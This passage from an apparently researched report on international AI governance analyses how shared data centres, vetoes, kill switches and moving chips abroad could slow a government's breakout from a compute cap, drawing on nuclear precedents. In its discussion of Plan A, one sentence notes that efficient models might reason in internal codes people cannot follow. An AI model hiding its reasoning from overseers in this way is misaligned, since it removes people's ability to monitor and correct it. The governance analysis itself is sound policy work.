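It thought that staff from several countries would watch one another, reducing the risk of diversion, the secret removal of material. The risk would fall further the more closely they took part in operations, unless they colluded. Fewer, larger plants would also let inspectors examine each one more thoroughly. Both arguments apply well to a data centre, where the equivalent of diversion would be a prohibited job hidden among lawful ones. A partner's engineer with full access to the scheduling system would have a good chance of noticing such a job.

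Breakout was harder to prevent. The group described a host country that expels the foreign staff, leaves the Non-Proliferation Treaty and runs the plant without international control. It thought that multinational staffing could deter this, but that the risk would depend on how well the partners could enforce their contract. It also recommended arranging for safeguards to continue after a breakout or the end of a partnership. The Treaty of Almelo has such a clause, which keeps the rules on safeguards and secrecy in force after a withdrawal until the partners agree on new ones.

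Nuclear experience is a misleading guide to choosing a host for AI chips. The group listed three options: a site with special legal status outside the host's normal jurisdiction, a state that already had the technology, and a state that did not. It associated breakout with the third. France was a reassuring host for Eurodif because it already had nuclear weapons and would have gained little by seizing a plant full of its partners' uranium.

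The same reasoning would put AI chips in the United States or China, which have the most advanced AI. But a limit on AI would restrain these two countries as well, and either could gain a great deal by seizing the chips and training a more powerful model. Eurodif's good record on breakout is therefore weak evidence for putting a joint data centre in either country.

On assurance of supply, the group noted that enrichment capacity exceeded demand. It also noted that multinational ventures needed a sound business case to survive, as the troubles of both European companies had shown. A joint data centre would probably find users more easily than Eurodif found buyers for Italy's uranium. But its owners would have to agree on new investment far more often, because chips have a short commercial life. Urenco's partners had trouble agreeing even on plants that lasted for decades.

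### Shared staff and unanimous consent in a data centre

A data centre could copy Urenco's international staffing by putting engineers from every partner country in the control room. They would be more useful than visiting inspectors because they would know the normal pattern of work and could refuse to start a suspicious job. If the host expelled them, it would lose some of the people who kept the cluster running and reveal its intentions to the other partners.

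The host could reduce that loss by training replacements beforehand. Shared staffing therefore offers an early warning and perhaps a delay, if the host's engineers cannot run the site without foreign colleagues. It also increases the risk of leaks, so the partner with the best AI models might send only less sensitive work to the site and keep those models away from it, as France kept its barrier technology from its partners.

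Urenco's unanimity rule could cover decisions such as moving chips, admitting a new class of customer, or approving a training run above a certain size. Any one partner could then prevent a large run. Unanimity has the opposite effect in the MIRI draft, where the council needs consensus to find a violation, so the accused government can protect itself by voting no.

More partners make approval of a prohibited run less likely but increase the chance that one of them will block a lawful one. Suppose that each partner, independently of the others, has a 20 per cent chance of agreeing to a prohibited run in a crisis and a 5 per cent chance of refusing a lawful one for political reasons:

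| Partners who must consent | All approve a prohibited run | At least one blocks a lawful run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 23% |

The percentages are invented, and close allies would probably not decide independently. But the pattern would hold for many other values, and it favours a small group of partners who do not usually take the same side. It is also a reason to limit the veto to large runs, so that a political quarrel does not interrupt everyday services. Urenco's veto is broader, because even exports of enriched uranium outside the three countries need unanimous approval.

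A vote cannot stop a government that has seized the building where the chips are kept. The veto would have to be built into the machinery, like the codes in Plan A. Each partner could hold a digital key that the chips need before they can work together on a large job. Like the codes, this veto would be vulnerable to hacking.

### Dividing the technology and the output

Urenco's partners divided up the ability to make new centrifuges. The ability to make AI chips is already divided in a similar way, since it depends on American designers, Taiwanese factories and Dutch machinery. This division could keep a host from replacing the chips it seized, but those chips would keep working until they wore out. To slow a breakout, the partners would need to divide something the site uses every day, such as the digital keys, essential software or specialised network equipment that only one partner can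 repair.

Like Plan A's codes, this kind of division also gives each partner a veto. The partners could weaken the veto by letting any three of five authorise a job, for instance, but two allies would then need only one more partner to approve a prohibited run.

Eurodif's rights to output would be easy to copy. A country that paid for a tenth of the chips could receive a tenth of the computing time, as members of jointly owned scientific supercomputers do. The country could sell any unused time through an ordinary cloud contract, so it would be less of a burden than Italy's unwanted uranium.

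However, computing time is easier to deny than uranium. A reactor operator can store several years of fuel at home, which gives it time to look for another supplier, whereas a company that relies on a remote data centre loses service as soon as the host disconnects it. Partners could keep copies of their finished models but would still need chips to run them.

The Eurodif dispute took twelve years to settle, more than twice the useful commercial life of most AI chips. Small partners would therefore need protection that worked without a court judgment. They could use either of two protections that Iran lacked: paying for computing time as they received it instead of lending the construction money in advance, or placing their investment with a bank in another country that would return it if the host cut them off.

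Because Urenco has plants in three countries, a host that cut off its partners could lose access to the plants on their territory in return. Three data centres with a third of the chips each would give the partners the same leverage over one another. Splitting the chips would also slow a breakout. If 100,000 H100-equivalents were divided equally, each host would have about 33,000, which would take 35 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, compared with 11.6 days for all 100,000. But three governments could then seize chips, and if one of them did, the others would have an obvious reason to take the chips on their own soil before they fell behind.

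## Proposals for shared international AI facilities

Several published plans apply joint ownership to AI. Some would create one shared project and forbid anyone else to train the most powerful models. Others would give countries that cannot afford frontier machines a share in one, and leave everyone else free to build their own. Only the monopoly plans deal directly with breakout, because they would take frontier training away from national governments. Under the plans that widen access, a government that might break an agreement would keep any machines it already had.

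### Plans for a monopoly on frontier training

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a single secure laboratory for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work better than people. Only MAGIC could train models with more than 10^24 FLOP, which the MIRI draft later set as a limit for everyone. Member governments would require cloud companies to stop larger training runs elsewhere. MAGIC's researchers would start with models at about the level of GPT-4, try to make them provably safe, and build more capable ones only if they succeeded. *Taking control* (2023) combines the same consortium with a global compute cap, so that its researchers would not have to race.

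A later plan would create an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR). It would concentrate most advanced chips, including those that run finished models, in a few secure sites, beginning with the largest existing ones. Its decision-making would follow the model of the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of six countries under a common executive in 1952.

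Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a partnership between the United States, its allies and Western AI companies. It would begin with a pilot project and grow with each generation of chips. Belfield would not ban private frontier training, but manufacturers would sell the newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else, so private developers would have to join it or build smaller models. The partnership would exclude China because of the risk of espionage.

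Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the organisation that built the first global satellite network. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would need the project's approval for any run above 10^27 FLOP. China could join later, and countries that stayed out but kept to the limit would receive a share of the profits.

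Most of these monopolies would cover training but not the chips capable of it. Under MAGIC, cloud companies would keep their data centres and promise not to exceed the threshold. Belfield's partnership would pass its chips on to licensed companies once a newer generation arrived, and Forethought's draft lets members buy frontier chips. Belfield expected training runs around 2028 to need about a million H100s. A shared site of that size would hold only about 6 per cent of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. A government planning a breakout could order its own cloud companies to start training without touching the shared site. The IOCCR would make this much harder by gathering most of those chips as well.

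### Plans to widen access

People have used the label "CERN for AI" loosely, for proposals ranging from a European research institute to Belfield's partnership. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, lets European countries share machines that none of them could easily afford alone. Belfield thinks the comparison is misleading because AI has great military value, unlike particle physics.

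In the most detailed European proposal, *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) call for an EU-led institution to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI, with Britain, Switzerland and Canada among the founders. They do not seek a monopoly for it, and they estimate that it would cost €30–35 billion over three years. Spent entirely on chips, €30 billion would buy roughly a million H100s at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, but spending on staff, buildings and electricity would reduce that number considerably.

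In February 2025 European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced €20 billion of EU money for such a partnership. Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025) quotes Kimmo Koski, head of Finland's CSC computing centre, who thought the EU should build on the supercomputers it already shared.

Martinet, Abecassis and colleagues, in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), address a wider group of middle-sized economies, which they call bridge powers. They put the EU's share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 5 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for China. A country in this position can either rely on foreign models and risk losing access to them, or use less AI and fall behind. Martinet and colleagues want these countries to pool their chips and researchers to build competitive models of their own.

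A shared facility would protect its members against being denied access, but it would also add another frontier developer. Under a compute cap, inspectors would have to watch its data centres as closely as American or Chinese ones, because any site with a million H100-equivalents, regardless of owner, could perform 10^26 FLOP in about 28 hours.

| Proposal | Who holds the chips | Where they stand | Who may use them or their output |
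|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Not specified | A neutral country, such as Singapore | MAGIC's researchers; all members share the benefits |
| IOCCR | The organisation | A few remote sites | Member states, for approved uses and within quotas |
| Belfield's partnership | The partnership | The United States | The US government first, then allies and licensed companies |
| Intelsat for AGI | The project, in which states and companies buy shares | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | Members; other countries that keep the rules can buy access |
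| CERN for AI (Petropoulos and colleagues) | A European public body | None of the blueprint's chapters is about location | Members, with sensitive work reserved for full members |

### Who would vote

Urenco's three governments decide by unanimity, but none of these plans would give every member a veto. Intelsat shows how a dominant country can share some control while keeping most of it. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the interim agreements the United States signed with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia in 1964. Votes depended on each country's expected use of the satellites. The United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 per cent.

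Fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5 per cent of the vote on top of the American share. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5 per cent, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

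The United States got early control by promising to renegotiate later. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped its vote at 40 per cent. American officials had expected this and cared most about the early choice of satellite. The United States might be less willing to accept such a bargain for AGI if it thought an early lead would keep growing.

Forethought's draft for AGI would give the United States 52 per cent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. It would reserve 10 per cent for all countries that follow the rules and offer the remaining 23 per cent to new members and companies. With its majority, the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

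The consent of the founders matters more than the two-thirds vote. Companies can buy up to 23 per cent of the shares but cannot vote. If they bought all of these and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, which is just over two-thirds. The founders' consent rule would still let any four of the nine founders block a major decision, but the draft treaty attached to the proposal omits that rule and requires only two-thirds of the votes.

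Belfield considers unanimity, one vote per country and votes weighted by money as voting rules. Belfield expects the United States to reject all three because it might be outvoted or deadlocked. It would instead consult its allies and then decide. The allies could still object, or leave and take their resources with them, including Dutch chip-making machinery and Taiwanese factories. The nearest model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies pay for different levels of access to an American-led project.

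Petropoulos and colleagues would put a representative of each member state on the board, weight votes partly by investment, and require a weighted supermajority for major decisions. The IOCCR would have a strong executive that national governments could check and a parliament could dismiss. A large enough minority of members could also force it to pause AI development. Hausenloy and colleagues give no voting rule, so it is unclear whether the United States or China could approve or veto a training run at MAGIC on its own.

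### What would happen if a host or member took over

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore because of its stability, technical expertise and good relations with both Washington and Beijing. They do not discuss what would happen if the host seized the laboratory. Their precautions, such as background checks, biometric locks and machines cut off from the internet, are meant to stop spies and leaks. Cutting the machines off might even help a host government that seized the laboratory, because members abroad could not shut them down remotely. The chips would need some other safeguard, such as permits that expired unless an official renewed them on site.

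American control is the default in Belfield's plan. The clusters would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them. If Washington excluded its allies, they could cut off chip supplies, but that would not stop the machines already installed. The same paper describes a stronger safeguard, digital keys that would let every party veto a frontier run, but only as part of a separate agreement on chip exports.

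Belfield considered spreading the partnership's chips over several countries. This would slow training and make the sites harder to secure and monitor. In one experiment, a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train across separate locations. Belfield also thought a single cluster would make it easier to show outsiders that nobody was running a secret project.

Forethought's 2026 plan explicitly addresses an American takeover of the project. Half of the project's chips would be outside the US, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), divide them among the founders, and unlock them only with the consent of two-thirds of them. If these safeguards worked, a US government that seized the American sites would have neither working chips nor the latest models.

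The plan does not specify whether one founder could use a kill switch alone. If so, New Zealand could shut down American data centres over an unrelated dispute. If all nine founders had to agree, the United States could veto any shutdown of its own data centres. The chips need the complete weights to run a model, so splitting the weights protects stored copies better than a model in daily use, unless the hardware can keep the site's own engineers from accessing the weights.

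The original Intelsat did not have to depend on a host country for its satellites, because they were in orbit. Forethought's 2025 report on Intelsat's history leaves open whether partners could enforce an AGI agreement against a member that had gained a decisive advantage.

The IOCCR would rely on a collective off-switch that a minority of members, perhaps 30 per cent, could trigger. With 20 members, six could stop the chips. If each member had an even chance of acting against a real violation, and decided independently, at least six would act 98 per cent of the time, but a majority of 11 would act only 41 per cent of the time. If each had a 10 per cent chance of misusing the switch in an unrelated quarrel, at least six would do so about 1 per cent of the time. But governments act in blocs, and any bloc of six members could switch off everyone's AI.

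The sites would be far from cities so that individual states could bomb them if the off-switch failed. The plan therefore ultimately depends on the same willingness to attack as Plan A and the MIRI draft. The Coal and Steel Community offers no guidance here because its mines and steelworks stayed where they were and its members had no way to disable one another's.

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes that one or more companies with shareholders in many countries develop AGI, under arrangements that make expropriation less likely. Foreign shareholders would give a host government diplomatic and financial reasons not to seize a company. These reasons would carry less weight with a government that believed AGI would decide its place in the world.

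### LUMI and the Swiss network

Governments already share supercomputers on a much smaller scale. LUMI, which opened in 2022 in the Finnish town of Kajaani, belongs to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, an EU body. EuroHPC's governing board consists of the European Commission, 37 states and three private members, according to the Joint Undertaking's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026). CSC, which signed a hosting agreement with EuroHPC, runs the data centre that houses LUMI. The LUMI website lists eleven countries in its hosting consortium, including non-EU members Norway, Iceland and Switzerland.

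LUMI's budget was just over €202 million, according to its visitor material (2023). The EU paid half and the consortium countries paid the rest, and they split the computing time the same way. According to Lappalainen's *LUMI for Business*, researchers across Europe can apply for EuroHPC's half by submitting proposals for peer review. Each consortium country allocates its own share under its own rules, as it would with time on a national machine.

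LUMI's arrangement resembles Eurodif's division of uranium, but with an important difference in ownership. France dominated Eurodif and hosted its plant. Finland hosts LUMI, but an EU body owns it, and Finland is bound by EU law. The partners seem satisfied enough to continue, as EuroHPC has signed a contract for a successor at the same site, LUMI-AI, with six partner countries. According to Sigma2's *Norway joins LUMI-AI, Europe's new AI supercomputer* (2026), Norway is contributing €20.4 million for a share larger than its most powerful national supercomputer.

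LUMI's entire budget would have bought about 7,000 H100s at the 2025 price. The machine uses older processors, so its size in H100-equivalents is smaller. Even 7,000 would be less than 1 per cent of the 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus site in May 2026. Finland, like Kazakhstan with its uranium, has little to gain from a seizure, so the fact that it hasn't seized LUMI is weak evidence that a host would leave a much larger facility alone.

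Switzerland's International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) shares access to supercomputers but not their ownership. The Swiss foreign ministry founded it in 2024 with the technical universities in Zurich and Lausanne, CSC, the research network Data Science Africa and others. ETH Zurich (2024) invited partners to contribute computing power, expertise or money, and still had to draft the governance rules when the network began. ICAIN has no central laboratory, although ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) repeats the description "CERN for AI". The network uses LUMI and also Alps, a Swiss supercomputer that went into production in January 2025.

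Alps has more than 10,000 of Nvidia's GH200 chips, according to the blog post *Swiss AI Initiative* (2026). A GH200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so Alps amounts to roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.3 per cent of Prometheus. Belfield gives the same figure for the generation of clusters that trained GPT-4 in 2022. Alps would still exceed a strict cap.

ICAIN is based in a neutral country, but it was not designed to have the authority over other countries' chips that a neutral custodian would need. The Alps supercomputer is Swiss and located in Switzerland, and partners without a supercomputer depend on the centres that offer them time.

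### Concentration of power and the most valuable target

The main objection to a frontier monopoly is that it concentrates too much power. Whoever controlled MAGIC would have the world's most capable models and no lawful competitor, and the better the monopoly worked, the larger their lead would be. A state that captured MAGIC would get the chips, the training code and the finished models together, whereas a state that seized an ordinary data centre might get only the chips.

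Belfield accepts that moving from perhaps four frontier projects to one would concentrate power further, but argues that the cost of training is already concentrating it. If a leading cluster costs hundreds of billions of dollars, the realistic alternatives to an allied project are a few very large companies or a single government. Several governments would watch an allied project, and no leader could easily use it for a surprise attack without the others finding out. Belfield ranks it above corporate and national projects on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, but second on security and last on feasibility.

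Forethought adds that countries in a coalition will demand checks because each fears domination by the others. A monopoly would also leave no rivals that could overtake the project if it paused, and even a few months' pause could be valuable at a dangerous stage. Forethought still lists concentration of power among its main hesitations, especially when the project is compared with well-regulated private companies.

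The IOCCR's answer is that competition would concentrate power anyway, because companies and governments that handed more decisions to AI would overtake those that did not. The organisation itself could use advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as safety research and defence. Members would hold the off-switches independently, so they could stop the organisation if somebody took control of it.

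These answers work best against a single government's project. Belfield's partnership is less of an improvement than it looks, since the US government would still host and guard the clusters and make the decisions. An ally could discover a misuse of power there but would be unable to stop it. Forethought's kill switches and the IOCCR's off-switches would provide a way to stop it, but they would also let foreign governments interrupt lawful work.

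A shared project would also be harder to keep secret. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb, as proof that 130,000 people can keep a secret. Belfield cites it as a warning, because Klaus Fuchs and several others on the project passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. Fuchs was a British citizen, so his case counts against bringing in allies, although Americans spied as well.

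In 2024 no AI company could reliably keep out organised criminals or disloyal employees, let alone a hostile state. To remedy this, Belfield proposes security at the level of a military intelligence site, with intrusive vetting, travel restrictions and windowless rooms. These measures would slow research and make it harder to recruit. Secrecy can also stop people from questioning bad assumptions, as it did when American officials greatly overestimated the Soviet bomber and missile forces.

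Hausenloy and colleagues propose letting many countries join the moratorium but admitting only a few carefully chosen people to the most sensitive research. This would reduce leaks, but most members would have to trust a laboratory whose work they could not see. They also suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories. This would keep research varied and leave less to capture at any one site, but they acknowledge that a network would be harder to secure and control.

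The case for a monopoly is weaker if the alternative is a cap that applies to everyone. Under the MIRI draft, nobody would train frontier models, so a government that seized a data centre would have to start from models that already existed. If a shared laboratory kept making progress, the models a government could steal from it would improve every year.

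## Does moving chips abroad lengthen breakout time?

Moving chips abroad lengthens the owner's breakout time, but only slightly unless almost all of them are moved. Proposals disagree on whether chips should leave their owner's country. Scher and colleagues would leave large data centres where they are, while *AI 2040* and Forethought's international AGI project would put much of the capacity in other countries.

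### How many chips have to leave

The single-site calculation needs one change, which is to subtract the chips a state cannot use:

T = C / (N(1 − x)r)

T is the training time in seconds and C is the size of the run in FLOP. N is the number of H100-equivalents the state owns, x is the share of them beyond its reach, and r is the useful speed of each chip in FLOP per second. The table uses assumed values of N = 1 million, r = 10^15 and C = 10^26.

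| Share beyond the state's reach | Chips left | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 28 hours |
| 50% | 500,000 | 56 hours |
| 90% | 100,000 | 12 days |
| 99% | 10,000 | 116 days |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 3.2 years |

These times are only illustrative because they leave out preparation, crashes and experiments, but the pattern does not depend on the exact values. Sending the first 900,000 chips abroad adds about ten days to breakout time. The next 90,000 add more than three months, and the next 9,000 add almost three years. A partial transfer therefore costs nearly as much as a full one but adds very little time.

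An agreement would do better to limit the number of chips kept at home than to set a share that must go abroad. For the run to take a year, a state could keep only about 3,200 H100-equivalents. That is 0.3 per cent of a stock of one million, but only about 0.02 per cent of the roughly 14 million that the five American companies in Epoch AI's count had at the end of 2025. If those companies kept 0.1 per cent, the run would take 83 days.

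Hidden chips limit how much any transfer can lengthen breakout time. A state that had hidden 10,000 H100-equivalents, the low end of MIRI's guess for the number hidden worldwide, could finish the run in 116 days even if it had sent every declared chip abroad. With 500,000, the high end, it would need 56 hours.

Moving a chip abroad does not by itself prevent its owner from using it. Companies routinely run jobs in data centres thousands of kilometres away, so an American company could start a prohibited run in Mongolia from an office in California. Unless someone at the site is able and willing to stop the run, x is zero, however many chips have left the country.

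Moving chips abroad also puts them within reach of the host government. If the United States sent 900,000 of its million chips to one host, a run on its remaining 100,000 would take 12 days instead of 28 hours, but a host that seized the 900,000 and could use them properly would need only 31 hours. The shortest breakout time worldwide depends on the largest stock that any single government can take over.

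Spreading the chips across many countries would lengthen breakout time, but there are too few countries to make every breakout slow. If the 193 UN members each held an equal share of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, each would have about 83,000 and could reach 10^26 FLOP, the present size of a training run, in two weeks. For every country to need a year, the world would have to reduce its stock to about 600,000 H100-equivalents.

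### Smaller runs and better algorithms

A run of 10^26 FLOP would no longer be unusually large for an advanced model. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than this to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that McCandlish attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Anthropic now recommends that regulation of large developers' models start at 10^25 FLOP, because a 10^26 threshold could miss capable ones. At 10^25, all the times in the table fall by a factor of ten, and a state with 99 per cent of its chips abroad needs 12 days.

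In a thread on the forum LessWrong about what this means for international agreements, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) called it "really bad news" for most plans that rely on verifying computing power. Plan A would make algorithms public, assuming that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If developers need fewer chips than the plan assumes, small unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concluded that the pause could not last as long.

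Vladimir Nesov replied in the same thread that the answer depends on how much computation the most dangerous capabilities require. Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, so the strongest could still have used more. Nesov guessed that one of the strongest models, Fable 5.0, took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that methods discovered since would cut this to about 10^26. If he is right, a state with 10,000 chips at home would need 347 days to train such a model with the old methods and 116 days with the new ones.

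If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the 116 days would fall to 39 after one year and 13 after two. A little over two years of such progress would cancel the benefit of removing nine-tenths of a state's remaining chips. Moving chips abroad does not remove what a country's researchers know, which is why both the MIRI draft and Plan A also restrict algorithms.

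The threefold figure may overstate what a state with few chips would gain. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements do little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In a hypothetical example, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. A state in a hurry might have to settle for a small run and miss much of the benefit. But the benefit depends on the run's size, not its speed, so a state willing to run 1,000 chips for three years would get all of it.

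Negotiators could also define the limit by what a model can do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, supports work on shared measures but warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, such as not capturing the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. For custody, a capability limit would at least show how far C had fallen, and so how many chips a state could safely keep.

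### What a host could do with seized chips

The formula gives the same breakout time for any government that controls the same chips, but a foreign host might lack an advanced model, training code, suitable engineers and spare parts.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, would fill much of the first gap. Scher and colleagues described two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, as near the frontier in 2025. A host could copy one before the seizure and run it as soon as it controlled the machines.

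Without training anything, the host could run many copies of an existing model to work on cyberattacks, weapons research or AI research. DeepSeek-R1, for example, uses about 37 billion of its parameters to produce each fragment of text, at roughly two operations per parameter. Running a model uses chips less efficiently than training does. If each chip achieves only a tenth of r, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could produce about 135 million fragments a second, enough for more than two million copies writing 50 fragments a second each. McCandlish expects AI progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much, so this use of the chips may matter more each year.

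An open model would also shorten some kinds of training. The host could use the site to improve DeepSeek-R1 with another 10^24 FLOP of training in under three hours. If it wanted to train a new model with 10^26 FLOP, the 4 × 10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek had already used would save it at most 4 per cent of the compute. Open models therefore help a host catch up with existing AI far more than they help it overtake existing AI.

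Code and staff are harder to replace. Public software such as Nvidia's Megatron can train a model across thousands of chips, but running it on a very large cluster takes skill. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same fault rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half-hour. Meta's software restarted the run almost every time without much human help. A host would need equally good software, or its r would be much lower. At a fifth of the speed assumed above, 100,000 chips would take 58 days instead of 12 to reach 10^26 FLOP.

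A shortage of spare parts would hardly affect a 12-day breakout. About half of Meta's interruptions came from faulty chips or their memory, which amounts to about 1.3 per cent of the chips in 54 days. At that rate, about 0.3 per cent would fail in 12 days, and the host could run the rest. About a quarter would fail over three years. Cutting off spare parts would therefore work best against a government that has few chips and needs to run them for a long time.

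Moving American or Chinese chips to a host without an AI industry puts them under the control of a country less able to use them. This would delay training a new frontier model by weeks or months, and running an existing one by perhaps hours.

### The dry tinder argument

The discussion so far concerns a fixed stock of chips. Writing for Forethought in July 2026, Tom Davidson argued that a pause could make a later breakout more dangerous if chips and algorithms accumulated during it. He compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire outside its gates and then fills its streets with wooden structures for studying the fire, which would make it spread faster if it got in.

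The fire is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that each generation soon builds a better one. Plan A would stop software progress shortly before this point, in about 2030, while the stock of chips kept growing. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as many chips would make the explosion about five times as fast. Forethought multiplies this out:

| Year the deal collapses | Chips compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Time for what would have taken a year |
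|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 25 | About 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 | About 600 | Less than a day |

More companies and countries would also have enough chips to attempt it. Each would have reason to fear that a rival would secretly start first, and so would have a reason to start first itself.

Growth on this scale offsets the benefit of moving chips abroad. With 100 times as many chips in 2033, the United States would have to put 99 per cent of them beyond its reach just to keep the number at home at its 2030 level. By 2040 the share would be 99.99 per cent. Plan A's cold storage would preserve roughly the original stock, so even if the arrangement worked perfectly, it would prevent chip growth from shortening breakout time but would not lengthen it, and better algorithms would still shorten it.

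How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. Davidson accepts that if an intelligence explosion were already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, making it faster would change little. But if the risk of extinction were 10 per cent, and a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented an explosion, building up a stockpile of them could make things much worse.

A commenter on Forethought's post doubted that more chips could compress a year into a day, because some steps have to happen in order. For example, extra chips do not shorten a week-long wait for the result of an experiment. If a tenth of the year consisted of such waiting, the explosion would take about 50 days in 2033 and 37 in 2040. The AI Futures Project's estimate already allows for some of this, since ten times the chips gives only five times the speed. The objection weakens the 2040 figure more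 than the general point, because even 50 days would leave other governments much less time than a year.

Davidson raised this problem when he commented on a draft of Plan A. Mowshowitz points to two replies, one in the plan's supplementary material and the other in the agreed destruction of chips added since the deal. The second works only if governments carry out the threat, which Davidson considers the plan's weakest point. Plan A also calls for the extra chips because they would let developers improve AI by making models larger while keeping their reasoning in readable language. More efficient models might reason in internal codes that people cannot follow. Davidson agrees that this is a big advantage but still leans towards limiting chips first, because governments could add them later more easily than remove them.

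Supporters of Plan A also argue that a large lawful stock makes hidden chips less important. A secret project with 100,000 chips would be far behind in a world with billions, but it might lead the world if governments had dismantled the rest. This argument is good while the deal holds, but if the deal collapsed and both sides destroyed their new data centres, the secret project would be competing against far fewer chips and could draw on ten years of published algorithms.

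A drawback of limiting chips is that better software, unlike hardware, can leak to secret projects. Forethought suggests favouring algorithms that work well only at large scale, and designing hardware and software so closely together that the best software runs badly on other machines. The second measure would help against a covert cluster but not against a host that seized a lawful site, because the host would then have the matching machines.

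### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

The Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946, written for an American government committee chaired by Dean Acheson, proposed a way to make seizing atomic plants unprofitable without making it slow. David Lilienthal led the consultants who wrote most of it, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was their main scientific influence. They concluded that inspectors could not reliably police atomic plants under national control. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control uranium supplies and run every plant capable of making material for bombs.

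The consultants thought a United Nations guard could be little more than a token defense against the country around a plant, so under their plan the authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among nations. If one government seized those on its territory, the others would have similar plants on their own soil and need not be at a disadvantage. At the time the United States had all the important plants, so other countries could only rely on American goodwill or build bombs themselves.

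For AI chips, this would mean several international data centres of about the same size, with at least one within reach of each great power. A breakout need not take years, as long as the other governments can respond before the first to seize a site gains a decisive lead. Suppose the United States and China each have a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and China takes over its site three days after the United States does. If both teams were equally capable, the American run of 10^26 FLOP would finish 12 days after the American takeover, and the Chinese run would finish after 15. If each site were 100 times larger, the American run would finish in under three hours, long before China had decided what to do. Geographical balance therefore works only if the sites stay small enough that training takes longer than a government's response.

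The plants must also be equally useful to the governments that might seize them. A data centre in a country without experienced engineers would do little to balance one in the United States. In 1946 most countries lacked atomic expertise too, and the consultants hoped that the authority's research and international staff would spread it. Spreading AI expertise in this way would enable more governments to break the cap.

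A more basic difference between atomic plants and data centres is what happens after a seizure. A second country's bombs might deter the first from using its own, but training a second prohibited model would not make the first one safe. A balanced response reduces the danger that one country will dominate the rest. But if the main danger is that nobody can control the AI, as Scher and colleagues believe, the response doubles the number of projects that might cause a disaster. Those who share their view would want other governments to stop the first training run, and a matching data centre does not help them do that.

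### What became of it in the Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented the American proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. The Baruch Plan kept the international authority but added swift punishment for violations, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working.

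Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then negotiate controls. The Soviet government also refused to give up its veto and objected to foreign ownership of plants on its territory. In December the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

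The negotiations failed mainly over the veto, international control and the sequence of disarmament, so nobody tried the geographical balance. Countries would probably disagree about the sequence again with AI chips. Moving the chips abroad would take years, and the table shows that an owner that had moved 90 per cent of them could still break out within two weeks. The rival would get most of its protection when the last few per cent moved, but the owner would have the most reason to keep those chips until everyone else had complied.

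## Can a host state be kept from seizing the chips, and can it protect them?

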